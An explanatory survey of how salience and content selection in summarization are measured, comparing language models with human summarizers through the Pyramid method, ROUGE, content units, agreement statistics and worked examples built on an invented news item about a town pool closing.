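# What language models and people treat as important when they summarize

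## What does it mean to select important content for a summary?

Automatic summarization uses a computer program to shorten a text while keeping its most important information. Work on it began in the 1950s, and for decades programs selected sentences by simple rules such as counting words. *What Matters to an LLM?* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people now do most summarization by prompting a large language model. Such a model has learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next word, so it can write a summary in reply to a plain instruction (the prompt).

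In *Automatic summarising*, Sparck Jones (1998) described a summary as a reduction of a source text, made by selecting, or generalising about, what is important in it. She divided the work into three stages: interpreting the source, turning that interpretation into a plan for the summary, and writing the summary. Content selection, which means choosing which information from the source to include, happens in the second stage.

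That description depends mostly on the word "important", which researchers long left undefined. Peyrard (2018), in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*, complained that the field had built systems to score well on standard test sets while the idea of importance stayed vague. The technical term for importance is salience, and a piece of text is salient if it deserves a place in a summary.

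### Coverage, faithfulness and salience

Take a short invented news item:

> Harwick's council voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday to close the town's outdoor swimming pool. The pool lost £180,000 last year, and engineers have found cracks in its main tank. About 300 people protested outside the town hall before the vote. The council will sell the site for housing and expects to raise £2 million. The pool opened in 1936. The nearest public pool is 14 miles away.

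A reader interested in the council's reasons might write: "Harwick's council voted 7 to 4 to close the outdoor pool. The pool lost £180,000 last year, and engineers have found cracks in its main tank." Someone who swims at the pool might write: "Despite a protest by about 300 people, Harwick's council voted to close the outdoor pool. The council will sell the site for housing, and the nearest public pool is 14 miles away."

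Both summaries are accurate. The item contains roughly ten facts (researchers call such small pieces of meaning "content units"). Each summary keeps four of them, but only the closure appears in both.

Coverage is how much of the source, or of its important content, a summary includes. By a simple count, the two summaries have equal coverage, with four of the ten facts each. Faithfulness is whether the source supports what the summary says. Both summaries are faithful, but one stating that the council closed the pool "because engineers declared it unsafe" would not be, since the item mentions cracks but no such declaration. That summary would still include the main event, so a summary can select important content and still report it inaccurately.

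A summary can also be accurate but leave out the most important fact, as this one does: "Harwick's outdoor pool, which opened in 1936, lost £180,000 last year. About 300 people protested outside the town hall, and the nearest public pool is 14 miles away." Every statement is true, and the summary again includes four of the ten facts, but a reader would never learn that the pool is closing. This is a failure of salience, which neither checking for errors nor counting facts would catch.

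According to Sparck Jones, two careful people may select different content because they have different purposes in mind for the summary. She regarded the general-purpose summary as an illusion, because what a summary should contain depends on who will read it and what they will do with it. Even writing a summary that seems only to mirror its source requires assumptions about its readers, for example that they know as much about the subject as the original readers did.

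Peyrard modeled this dependence by making the importance of a piece of information proportional to *d*^α / *k*^β, where *d* is its weight in the source, *k* is its weight in what the reader already knows, and the exponents α and β set how much each weight counts. Suppose both exponents equal 1 and two facts have the same weight in the Harwick item: the pool's loss and the distance to the next pool. If the distance has four times the weight of the loss in what a local swimmer already knows, the loss is four times as important for that swimmer. For a newcomer who knows neither, the two facts are equally important.

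Under the same model, we can expect summarizers to disagree when many facts have similar scores, because many different summaries are then equally good. There are few good summaries to choose from when a few facts score far higher than the rest. Peyrard reported that quantities built in this way correlate well with human judgments of summaries, but the formula requires an estimate of the reader's prior knowledge.

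Summarization is also different from data compression, although both make things shorter. The 2019 paper *An information theoretic model for summarization, and some basic results* starts with a weather checklist that has five of its seven entries ticked, treats it as too detailed, and offers more than one acceptable shorter version. The paper argues that a summarizer has to consider how important an event is as well as how likely it is.

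### Copying sentences and writing new ones

Extractive summarization builds a summary by copying sentences from the source, so the task is to label each sentence 1 (include) or 0 (leave out). Abstractive summarization writes new sentences, as people normally do. It produces the summary one word at a time, with each word depending on the source and the words already written. Hybrid systems first extract key material, then use it to guide the writing.

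Zhang, Yu and Zhang (2024), in *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization*, illustrate the difference between extractive and abstractive summaries with a news article about Nik Wallenda, a high-wire performer who planned to walk on top of a turning 400-foot observation wheel in Orlando. The extractive summary consists of three sentences copied from the article. They cover the planned walk, his earlier walks across the Grand Canyon and Niagara Falls, and a pair of walks between Chicago skyscrapers. The abstractive summary combines the three earlier feats into one sentence and adds that Wallenda did not expect to stay up for the wheel's full 20-minute turn.

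The survey also prints a reference summary of the article. Reference summaries are written by people, and researchers compare other summaries against them. In most standard datasets, they serve as the correct answer. This one gives the date of the stunt but never mentions the wheel. Of the three summaries, only this one includes the death of Wallenda's great-grandfather, and it gives the year, 1978, which does not appear in the article as printed. A single reference reflects what one person knew and included, so a system that named the wheel and left out the great-grandfather would score lower against this one, even though plenty of readers would prefer its choice.

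Extractive summaries can repeat themselves and read awkwardly. Zhang and colleagues call them inherently faithful, which is mostly right, but a copied sentence that begins with "he" or "this" can seem to refer to the wrong thing without the sentences that surrounded it in the source. Sparck Jones described systems that also copied the preceding sentence to avoid this problem. Abstractive summaries are more concise and flexible but can contain statements that the source does not support.

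Content selection is also much easier to trace when a summary copies sentences from the source. If an abstractive summary of the Harwick item mentions the pool's "money troubles", reasonable people could disagree about whether it has kept the £180,000 loss. A similar problem arises in training extractive systems, because human reference summaries seldom consist of copied sentences and so don't show which source sentences to select. Researchers commonly choose these sentences with a program that adds them one at a time, each time taking the one that most increases the overlap in wording with the reference, and stops when no sentence increases it further.

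### From visible scores to inferred priorities

An advantage of the early extractive systems was that anyone could look up why a sentence had made it into the summary. Luhn (1958), in *The Automatic Creation of Literature Abstracts*, had an IBM 704 scan the full text of an article and score each word by its frequency and distribution. The program then scored the sentences based on their words and printed the highest-scoring ones as an "Auto-Abstract". Edmundson (1969), in *New Methods in Automatic Extracting*, added cue words, words that also appear in the title or headings, and the location of the sentence as clues. Location rules can produce lead bias, a preference for early material beyond what its content warrants.

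Later systems used the relationships between sentences. In *LexRank*, Erkan and Radev (2011) treated a set of news reports as a network in which two sentences are linked if their wording is similar enough, with rare words counting more than common ones. A sentence with many links is central, and the method takes centrality as a sign of salience. In one example, which uses eleven sentences from reports on Iraq's dispute with weapons inspectors, a sentence announcing that Iraq "refuses to back down" is the most central when the similarity threshold is low. It has nine links, including one to itself, but keeps only the link to itself when the threshold is high. The ranking therefore depends on an explicit threshold that the researcher chooses.

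The full LexRank method also weights the links, so that a link from a central sentence counts for more than one from a marginal sentence. Each sentence divides its score equally among its neighbours, and the calculation repeats until the scores settle. This guards against a small group of off-topic sentences raising one another's scores. The system came first in more than one task of a 2004 evaluation.

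Another family of programs, which Sparck Jones called fact extraction, searched each source for kinds of fact that the developers had listed in advance. Such a program reports what is on its list even when the source's author would have considered it minor. Frequency, location and centrality are instead measured from the source itself, but as Peyrard pointed out, they only correlate with importance. They can miss an important fact that appears only once, in the last line.

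A prompted language model returns only a finished text, with no list of important content or sentence scores, so researchers have to infer what the model treats as important from what it keeps. They usually do this by limiting the summary's length. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes and colleagues (2025) had 13 models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, summarize the same documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. They then tracked which questions about each document could still be answered from the summaries. This method assumes that a model drops the least important information first, so the information it keeps at 10 words ranks highest.

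Zhou and colleagues applied the same idea to single words. They had seven models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families write ten summaries of each document, with target lengths from 10 to 100 words. A word that appears in eight of the ten gets a score of 0.8. About half of the scores were 0.1, meaning the word appeared in only one summary, and only a small fraction were 0.8 or higher.

Importance inferred in this way is observed salience. Stated salience is the rating a model or person gives when asked directly how important something is. Asking for ratings would be far simpler, but Trienes and colleagues found that the models' ratings were not useful for predicting what the same models kept in their summaries. Measuring observed salience assumes that models roughly respect the word limit and that their longer summaries build on the shorter ones. Trienes and colleagues checked both assumptions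 and found that they largely held. A fact may also be kept partly because it is short, since "7 to 4" fits into a ten-word summary more easily than a description of a protest outside a town hall.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window and measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If part of a long document doesn't fit, the model never receives it, so its absence from the summary isn't evidence of the model's priorities. For two of their datasets, Trienes and colleagues used only documents of up to 2,000 tokens so that the smaller models could read them whole. They gave their meeting transcripts, which averaged almost 11,000 words, only to models with windows of more than 32,000 tokens.

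### Putting a number on agreement

Comparing two selections, whether made by two people or by a person and a model, requires a measure of agreement. Two kinds of measure are common in this field.

Rank correlation (usually Spearman's) measures how closely two rankings of the same items match. It is 1 when the order is the same, 0 when the rankings are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Suppose Ana ranks five facts from the Harwick item as closure, loss, cracks, protest, opening date, while Ben ranks them closure, cracks, loss, opening date, protest. Their rankings differ by two swaps of neighbouring facts, which gives a correlation of 0.80.

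When people mark sentences instead of ranking them, the obvious measure is the share of sentences on which they made the same decision. This can mislead badly. Say Ana and Ben each read an article of 20 sentences and mark the 5 most important, and 3 of their choices coincide:

| | Ben marks it | Ben leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana marks it | 3 | 2 |
| Ana leaves it | 2 | 13 |

They made the same decision on 3 + 13 = 16 sentences, so their raw agreement is 16/20 = 0.80. Most of that agreement comes from the 13 sentences that neither marked, and two people choosing at random would also leave most sentences unmarked. Each marked a quarter of the sentences, so by chance they would both mark a given sentence with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 and both leave it unmarked with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. Expected agreement is the sum, 0.625.

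Cohen's kappa removes this chance component:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For Ana and Ben, kappa is (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.175 / 0.375, or about 0.47. They achieved a little under half of the agreement possible beyond chance. If they had shared only one sentence, raw agreement would still have looked respectable at 0.60, but kappa would have been slightly below zero.

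Kappa also depends on the proportion of sentences people mark. If the article had 100 sentences and Ana and Ben again marked 5 each and shared 3, raw agreement would rise to 0.96 and kappa to about 0.58, even though their choices overlap as much as before. This makes it hard to compare kappas from studies that mark very different proportions of a text. Values between 0.41 and 0.60 are often called "moderate", but this convention has little evidence behind it.

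Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, compares the observed agreement with what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none beyond chance, and for Ana and Ben's 20 sentences it is 0.48. Its advantage is that it can handle more than two raters, missing answers and ordered scales such as ratings from 1 to 5. Trienes and colleagues used it to compare models, treating each model as a rater that marks every claim as in or out of the summary. In content analysis, where trained readers sort texts into categories, researchers conventionally want an alpha of at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.80.

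Two people's ratings can correlate strongly even when their agreement is low. If Ana rates three facts 1, 2 and 3 for importance and Ben rates them 3, 4 and 5, their rank correlation is a perfect 1, even though they gave no fact the same rating.

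## How is overlap in content between summaries measured?

Kappa and rank correlation compare decisions about a shared list of items, such as the sentences of an article. Two written summaries have no such list, so researchers first have to decide which statements express the same fact. Most break each summary into content units and look for each unit in the other summary. Some, including Trienes and colleagues, instead ask questions that a summary should be able to answer. Studies of novels link each summary sentence to the chapter it describes.

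### The Pyramid method

Nenkova and Passonneau proposed the best-known procedure, the Pyramid method, in 2004. Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007), in *The Pyramid Method*, described it in full and tested its reliability. The method takes the number of people who included a fact as evidence of how important that fact is. It works as follows:

1. Several people write summaries of the same source.
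2. An annotator compares the summaries and marks the words in each that express the same meaning. Each shared meaning becomes a content unit, which can be as small as one word but no larger than a clause. Clauses that appear in only one summary become units too.
3. Each unit gets a weight equal to the number of summaries that contain it.
4. An annotator looks for these units in a new summary and adds up their weights.
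5. Dividing this total by the highest total possible with the same number of units gives the Pyramid score.

The wording can vary within a unit. In one example, six people summarized reports about an industrial espionage dispute between General Motors and Volkswagen. All six mentioned that an executive named Lopez had moved from GM to VW, but one called it his "hiring", another called it his "recruitment", and a third wrote that he "left his job". All six mentions count as the same unit, with a weight of 6. The date of the move, March 1993, is a separate unit with a weight of 3 because only three people gave it.

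Suppose four people summarize the Harwick item and include these facts:

| Content unit | A | B | C | D | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council will close the pool | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| The pool lost £180,000 | yes | yes | yes | | 3 |
| Engineers found cracks in the tank | yes | yes | yes | | 3 |
| The council will sell the site for housing | | yes | | yes | 2 |
| About 300 people protested | | | | yes | 1 |

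A language model's summary includes the closure, the housing sale and the protest, so its total weight is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. The best possible summary with three units would include the closure, the loss and the cracks, for a total weight of 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. The model's Pyramid score is therefore 7/10 = 0.70.

The method is called a pyramid because there are usually only a few of the highest-weighted content units, which everyone includes, and many of the lowest-weighted ones, which only one person includes. More than one summary can get full marks. If two units share the highest weight and four share the next highest, a four-unit summary scores 1 by including both top units and any two of the other four, so six different selections score 1.

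This score resembles precision, the share of a summary's content that belongs there. A summary that reported only the closure would get a perfect 4/4. Nenkova and colleagues therefore defined a modified score, which divides by the best total for a summary with as many units as the human summaries contain on average. In the Harwick example that average is just over three, so rounding it to three gives the closure-only summary 4/10, or 0.40. The modified score is closer to recall, the share of the important content that the summary includes, but it doesn't penalize padding. If the model's summary also mentioned that the pool opened in 1936, which none of the four people included, its original score would fall to 7/12, or 0.58, while its modified score would stay at 0.70.

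The 2005 Document Understanding Conference, part of a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, was a good test of how consistently people apply the method. Volunteers matched 27 summaries on each of 20 topics against pyramids. On six of the topics, two volunteers worked independently, each looking for between 88 and 171 units. Their Krippendorff's alphas ranged from 0.49 to 0.68, and four of the six were below the conventional minimum of 0.667. Their scores agreed more closely, with correlations from 0.76 to 0.95 and an average difference of about 0.06, which Nenkova and colleagues treat as too small to matter. Two annotators can find different units in a summary and still arrive at similar totals, which is fine for ranking summarization systems but less reassuring for studying which facts a model keeps.

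### Why shared words cannot settle what was selected

It takes less work to have a program count the words that a summary shares with a human reference summary. The standard measure is ROUGE. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Researchers report these scores either as recall, the share of the reference's words that the summary contains, or as F1, which balances recall against the share of the summary's words that match.

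If the reference is "Harwick's council voted to close the outdoor pool", the sentence "Harwick's council voted to repair the outdoor pool" has a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.88 because it contains seven of the reference's eight words, even though it gets the decision wrong. "The town is shutting its open-air baths" reports the decision correctly but shares only the word "the" with the reference, so its recall is 0.13.

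Something similar happens with real summaries. In *QAPyramid*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) had people check ten systems' summaries of 50 news articles against human references. GPT-4 scored 0.13 on ROUGE-2 (F1), far below the 0.24 of BRIO, a model trained on this collection of news summaries. But the checkers found 55% of the reference content in GPT-4's summaries and 56% in BRIO's. Writing longer summaries helped GPT-4, and correcting for length and repetition lowered its score to 0.46 and BRIO's to 0.53. Even so, anyone looking only at ROUGE would have greatly overestimated the difference in what the two models selected.

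ROUGE is more useful for comparing systems by their average scores over many documents. Across the 25 automatic systems in the 2005 evaluation, ROUGE scores correlated with Pyramid scores at between 0.80 and 0.90.

### Atomic content units

Collecting several human summaries of every document is expensive. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, used a simpler procedure to build RoSE, a benchmark of about 22,000 annotated summaries from 28 systems. They divided one reference summary per document into atomic content units, each built around a single fact. Crowdworkers then marked whether each unit was present in a system's summary, and the summary's score is the share of units present. Agreement between crowdworkers (alpha) was about 0.75, compared with 0.66 and 0.49 for two earlier collections of human judgments.

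Because these units have no weights, the score measures how much of one writer's selection a summary reproduces. A fact that everybody would include counts no more than a detail that only that writer would include.

RoSE also shows where ROUGE is unreliable. Liu and colleagues used Kendall's correlation, which depends on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order and runs from −1 to 1. On news articles, ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.79 with the human unit scores when ranking systems, but only 0.47 when ranking different summaries of the same article. For pairs of systems with very similar unit scores, the correlation fell to 0.09, close to the 0 expected from guessing.

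### Checking content units automatically

Whether a summary contains a content unit is a yes-or-no question, so a program can attempt to answer it. A text entails a statement if anyone who accepts the text should also accept the statement. An entailment model is trained to predict whether a text entails a statement, contradicts it or does neither. *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation* (2021) kept human-written content units but used such a model to check for them. Later systems also automated splitting the text into units. *Towards Interpretable and Efficient Automatic Reference-Based Summarization Evaluation* (2023) used RoSE to train one model to extract facts from a reference and another to check for them in a summary. It also offered a one-stage version that predicts the score directly.

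How much does careful splitting help? Nawrath, Nowak and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation*, used the same entailment model with units from different sources. They then correlated the resulting scores with human Pyramid scores for individual summaries:

| Source of the units | RealSumm (one 64-word reference) | PyrXSum (one 21-word reference) | TAC09 (four references) |
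|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| A program that finds who did what to whom | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Whole sentences, not split | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.73 |

Human-written units did best on all three datasets. Splitting sentences mattered most for PyrXSum, where references have only about two sentences each, so a checker that accepts or rejects whole sentences has almost nothing to count. For the long references in TAC09, whole sentences did nearly as well as human-written units. When Nawrath and colleagues ranked systems instead of individual summaries, all four kinds of unit reached correlations of at least 0.92.

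The comparison slightly favours the human-written units, because the entailment model was trained on units of that kind. Still, GPT-4's units gave less accurate scores even though the researchers had read them and rated them about as highly as the human-written ones.

Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, gave the checking to a prompted language model instead. The model receives the summary and a list of key facts, which are content units that mention at most two or three people, places or other entities. For each key fact, it answers whether the summary contains it and lists the sentences that do. This is called key-fact alignment, and it yields two scores:

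completeness = key facts found in the summary / all key facts

conciseness = summary sentences that match a key fact / all summary sentences

A three-sentence summary that contains three of four key facts has a completeness of 75%. If only two of its sentences match a key fact, its conciseness is 67%.

When people wrote the key facts and GPT-4-turbo (a model from late 2023) checked summaries against them, the scores for individual news summaries correlated with human annotation at 0.69 for completeness and 0.51 for conciseness. G-Eval, in which GPT-4 rates a summary as a whole, reached only 0.31 on both. On single key facts, at least for short news summaries, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another (an alpha of 0.65 compared with 0.66).

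FineSurE can also have the language model write the key facts, but the correlations then fell to 0.57 and 0.44. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) describes the same fallback for documents without human key facts. It is convenient for comparing systems but a poor choice for comparing models' priorities with people's. If a model picks the key facts from the source, the summaries are measured against what that model treats as important.

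### Faults that can look like disagreement

Suppose a study finds that a model's summaries contain only 40% of the content units in human summaries. The model may have different priorities, but faults in the measurement could produce the same figure.

#### Unequal length

Recall-based scores tend to rise as a summary gets longer, and a copy of the whole source would score 100%. In RoSE's news data, summaries from the system GSum averaged 78 words and included 44% of the atomic content units, while those from another system, GLOBAL, averaged 56 words and included 36%. Their ROUGE-1 F1 scores were almost identical, at 45.5 and 45.2.

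To correct for this, Liu and colleagues multiplied the score of any summary longer than its reference by

exp((1 − summary length / reference length) / α)

where α controls how strong the penalty is. They chose α so that the corrected scores no longer correlated with length. This reduced the gap between GSum and GLOBAL from about eight percentage points to less than one (34.9 and 34.1). Zhang, Wan and colleagues set α to 6 for their own data, which means that a summary twice as long as its reference keeps about 85% of its score. They also needed a separate penalty for repetition, because Llama-3-8B sometimes got stuck repeating the same sentence and its summaries averaged 273 tokens.

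These corrections assume that the human reference has the right length, and they can hide a real advantage if longer summaries also select content better. Giving people and models the same word limit from the start is cleaner.

#### Too few human summaries

In the Harwick example, the model's summary contains one of the three facts in A's summary and all three facts in D's. It would score 0.33 with A as the only reference and 1.00 with D as the only reference.

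Nenkova and colleagues found that scores varied nearly as much in practice. They collected ten human summaries for each of three sets of news articles and scored each summary against pyramids built from the others. With a pyramid built from one other person's summary, the same summary could score anywhere from about 0.3 to almost 0.8. They also measured how often smaller pyramids disagreed with a nine-summary pyramid about which of two summaries was more informative, or whether they were equally informative. Pyramids built from one human summary disagreed 35% of the time, compared with 14% for four summaries and 10% for five. With four, the worse summary was almost never ranked above the better one. They recommended using four or five human summaries as a reasonable compromise between cost and stability.

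Teufel and van Halteren had concluded that 20 to 30 reference summaries were necessary, but they required a nearly identical ranking of all the summaries. Nenkova and colleagues ignored score differences below 0.06. If six systems score between 0.64 and 0.69, reversing their order gives a rank correlation of −1, even though Nenkova and colleagues would not consider any of the differences meaningful.

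RoSE and QAPyramid each rely on one reference per document. Averaging over many documents makes comparisons between systems more stable, but it can't recover the missing weights. Stable comparisons also require more documents than researchers typically use. Liu and colleagues estimated that a study of 100 documents has about a 20% chance of detecting a small real difference between two systems, compared with about 50% for a study of 500.

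#### Units that are too coarse or too fine

One reference summary in RoSE says that a British firm developed a malaria vaccine. A system's summary of the same article says that the vaccine took 30 years to develop but doesn't name the developer. Under the atomic-unit method, the summary gets no credit for "British firm developed the vaccine" because that statement is absent. Zhang, Wan and colleagues divide such statements into question-answer pairs, one for each detail attached to a verb, so the summary gets credit for saying that someone developed the vaccine.

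Splitting references into question-and-answer pairs produces 17 units per reference on average, compared with 11 atomic units. In 21% of cases, a summary contained only some of the details attached to a verb. The choice of unit affects scores considerably, so percentages from studies that use different units are not comparable. For the same 50 articles, summaries by the model BART contained 37% of the atomic units but 51% of the question-and-answer pairs.

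Very fine units can also distort the results by giving too much weight to events described in detail. The Harwick vote comes with a tally and a day, so it would produce several units, while the more important cracks in the tank might produce only two. A summary could then score higher by repeating the details of the vote than by mentioning the cracks.

#### Alignment errors

If a checker misses one matching fact in ten, a model and a person who kept the same facts will seem to share only 90% of them. The checker will probably miss heavily reworded facts more often than copied ones, because they are harder to recognize. A model that paraphrases freely could therefore appear to have more unusual priorities than one that copies.

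Human checkers make mistakes too. In the 2005 evaluation, one volunteer was short of time and skipped the script meant to keep the annotations consistent. On that topic, the two volunteers' modified scores differed by 0.10 on average, the largest gap among the six topics. One safeguard is to run pairs of human summaries through the same checker, so that the human ceiling contains the same kind of error as the comparison between models and people.

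#### A language model as judge

Some studies skip content units and ask a language model which of two summaries is better. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, tested nine fairly small models as judges, including versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3 with between 1 and 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The judges read an article, a human summary of 95 to 105 words and a machine summary written to a target of about 100 words, and chose the better summary. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times. Fang and colleagues measured the overlap between the two summaries with ROUGE and BLEU, another word-matching score.

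The judges seldom chose the human summary at any level of overlap. All but the smallest Gemma model chose the machine summary more often as its wording overlapped less with the human summary's. When the two summaries were very similar, the judges more often chose based on position, picking whichever came first or whichever came last.

This is a good reason not to treat such a verdict as a measure of content. It doesn't show that the judges preferred the machines' choice of facts, because low word overlap can reflect different facts or just different phrasing. The study had only one human summary per article and no independent judgment of which summary in a pair was better. Its pairs with the highest overlap were also unusual, because Fang and colleagues created them by asking models to rephrase the human summary while keeping its long phrases. Much larger models may behave differently.

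People's overall ratings have similar problems. Liu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well summaries covered the important information in news articles. GPT-3 got the highest average (3.76) and the human references the lowest (2.94). When workers rated the summaries without seeing the articles, these averages were almost the same (3.72 and 2.85). Across 12 other systems, average ratings with and without the article had a correlation of 0.93, and both rose strongly with the length of the summary. Workers can't judge content selection without the article, so the close match suggests that they weren't judging much of it with the article either.

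## How far do people agree with one another about what is important?

People who summarize the same text include different content, so no model could match all of them. Researchers therefore compare model–human agreement with agreement between people, which they call the human ceiling. Early measurements of this ceiling were so low that some researchers doubted whether picking out important content was a well-defined task.

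### Choosing sentences

Rath, Resnick and Savage ran one of the first tests of whether people agree on which sentences are important in *The formation of abstracts by the selection of sentences* (1961). Six people each chose the 20 sentences they considered most representative from each of ten *Scientific American* articles. On average, all six agreed on only 1.6 of the 20 sentences per article, or 8%.

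Unanimity among six people is hard to reach, though. If each sentence on one person's list had an independent 60% chance of being on each of the other five lists, all six people would share 0.6⁵ of their choices, which is also about 8%. Some sentences are more popular than others, which makes unanimity more likely, so pairs of people probably shared somewhat less than 60% of their choices.

Rath and colleagues found that people's choices of sentences varied less than random choices would. The choices of programs that scored sentences by their frequent words varied far less than people's did, but they agreed very little with people's choices, so the programs' consistency did not show that they had found what people considered important.

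When people repeated the task, they agreed with their own earlier choices only 55% of the time. Resnick (1961), in *Part II. The reliability of people in selecting sentences*, suggested that an article may have many equally representative sets of sentences.

People can disagree about what is important even when they have only two sentences to choose from. In *Generic Sentence Fusion is an Ill-Defined Summarization Task* (2004), Daumé and Marcu gave eight people pairs of sentences from computer product reviews. For each pair, participants wrote one sentence, about half as long as the original two combined, containing the important information. One pair was about an agreement AT&T and Digital Equipment made in June, after years of conflict, to settle their differences and develop a shared interface for computers and telephone exchanges. One participant kept the month but not the years of conflict.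 Another kept the years of separate work but left out Digital Equipment.

Daumé and Marcu then divided the original sentences into small facts and checked which facts three representative participants had kept. The kappas between participants were 0.20, 0.35 and 0.47. The kappas between each participant and the sentence in the review's published abstract were generally lower, between 0.18 and 0.25. Daumé and Marcu concluded that there was no measurable agreement, which overstates their result. All six kappas were above zero, and the highest equals that of Ana and Ben, who shared three of their five choices. Still, the participants clearly disagreed a good deal about what to keep from only two sentences.

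In 2018, Spala, Dernoncourt and colleagues argued in *A Comparison Study of Human-Evaluated Automated Highlighting Systems* that a more concrete task should produce more agreement. They asked 40 people to highlight about a fifth of the sentences in news articles, choosing those that would help a new reader understand the main point more easily and quickly. The average Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.16, and just two of the ten articles scored above 0.2. At an alpha of 0.16, if one person highlighted a sentence, another had about a 33% chance of highlighting it too, compared with 20% if they had chosen at random.

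Spala and colleagues thought the figure was low because the task was still too general. When they asked another 40 people to explain their highlights, most said they had chosen important sentences or the main topic, but others mentioned details or interesting facts. Spala and colleagues expected more agreement if people highlighted for a single purpose, such as finding new information, but didn't test this.

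People agreed more when judging highlights than when making them. New readers compared versions of the same article with different highlights, and they clearly preferred the sentences most of the earlier participants had chosen to the ones three summarization programs chose. They liked the least popular human choices least. This fits Resnick's suggestion, since a reader can approve of a good selection without having made the same one.

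### Graded salience

If one person's selection is unreliable, we can collect summaries from several people and count how many mention each item. Graded salience treats an item as more salient the more summaries mention it. The Pyramid method weights content units in the same way, but it takes those units from the summaries. Work on graded salience usually starts from a full list of items in the source, so an item that nobody mentions gets a score of 0, as the pool's opening date would in the Harwick example.

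Much of this work concerns entities, the people, places, things and ideas that a text refers to. Lin and Zeldes (2024), in *GUMsley*, began by labeling each entity as salient or not. They counted an entity as salient if it appeared in a human-written summary of the document. Their dataset covers 213 English documents in 12 genres, including conversations, fiction, travel guides and how-to guides, and only about 7% of its nearly 30,000 entities are salient.

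Annotators decided whether a given summary mentioned an entity, and on 24 of the documents they reached a kappa of 0.978, with news the lowest genre at 0.889. These figures measure agreement about what the summaries mention, not about what is important. Two annotators could agree perfectly that summary B mentions the cracks in Harwick's pool and summary D doesn't, even though the writers of B and D made different choices about what to include.

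GUMsley also tested how many of the salient entities three systems included in their summaries. The 2023 version of GPT-4 had an F1 score, calculated from entities instead of words, of 0.50, ahead of two older summarization models, BRIO (0.34) and CTRLSum (0.31). CTRLSum often copied the first sentence of the document, so most of the entities it included were salient, but it found only a fifth of the entities in the human summaries. GPT-4's scores ranged from 0.36 on video blogs to 0.71 on Reddit posts. When Lin and Zeldes told GPT-4 to include three of the salient entities, its overall score rose only to 0.59.

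The paper described the systems' performance as poor, but it compared each system with one human summary per document and did not give a second person the same test. If another careful writer would also have scored about 0.50, GPT-4 did as well as anyone could reasonably expect.

Lin and Zeldes (2025) collected five one-sentence summaries per document for the follow-up dataset *GUM-SAGE* and used them to score each entity from 0 to 5. They preferred this to asking people for ratings because an earlier crowdsourcing project had reached only about 63% agreement on entity salience and had discarded nearly 20% of its labels as untrustworthy. People wrote all five summaries for the test documents, but language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote four of the five for the 165 training documents. The training scores mostly reflect what models keep, so they are a poor standard for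 comparing models with people.

*Not Worth Mentioning?* (Zeldes, Conhaim and Levine, 2026) is a pilot study that applied graded salience to propositions, which here are roughly single clauses. It covered 32 documents in 16 genres, with five human summaries of each. Annotators checked each of the 3,779 propositions against all five summaries of its document, making almost 19,000 decisions.

The annotators' kappa was 0.65 under the strictest comparison. Many disagreements involved general statements in a summary that drew on several propositions in the source. For example, one summary said that some people were disappointed with the choice of museums for NASA's retired shuttles, while the article only quoted individual complaints. Excluding these disagreements raised kappa to 0.74. It rose to 0.84 when the comparison also ignored other inexact matches and treated propositions that repeat the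 same information as interchangeable. These kappas, like those in GUMsley, measure agreement about what a summary mentions.

The pilot's other figures show roughly how far the five summary writers agreed. A typical summary drew on about a tenth of the propositions. If the writers had chosen independently, about 59% of propositions would have appeared in no summary (0.9⁵), and if they had all chosen the same ones, 90% would have. The actual figure was about 72%, so the writers agreed well beyond chance, but their choices were still closer to independent than to identical.

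Among propositions that appeared in any summary, the largest group appeared in only one. Zeldes and colleagues contrast this with entities, saying that the largest group appears in no summary and the second largest in all five. They infer that writers differ more in the propositions they choose than in the participants they mention. This is plausible, but the contrast depends partly on how one counts entities. *What makes an entity salient in discourse?* (Zeldes and Lin, 2025), the source of the entity pattern, counts every mention, so a main character mentioned 40 times counts 40 times. By that count, over 62% of mentions belong to entities that appear in no summary and nearly 17% to entities that appear in all five. GUM-SAGE counts each entity once, and only 2.1% of its entities appear in all five summaries, compared with 8.9% that appear in one or two.

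### What raises or lowers agreement

Agreement depends partly on the size of the unit being compared. Suppose one person writes that Harwick's council will close the pool because it loses money, and another writes that the council will sell the pool's site for housing. They agree on two entities, the council and the pool, but make different claims. Comparing whole sentences can also hide differences, because two people could use different parts of the same source sentence. In the proposition pilot, summaries used only part of a sentence about as often as they used all of it (10.8% and 10.7% of sentences).

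Agreement also depends on the length of the summary. If Ana and Ben could each report only one fact about Harwick, both would probably choose the closure, and if they could report all ten, they would include the same facts. Most summaries fall between these extremes. Lin and Hovy, in *The Potential and Limitations of Automatic Sentence Extraction for Summarization*, reported an agreement score of 0.40 between people's 100-word news summaries, while the full articles scored 0.88. Almost everything in the summaries was in the articles, but people chose different content for their 100 words.

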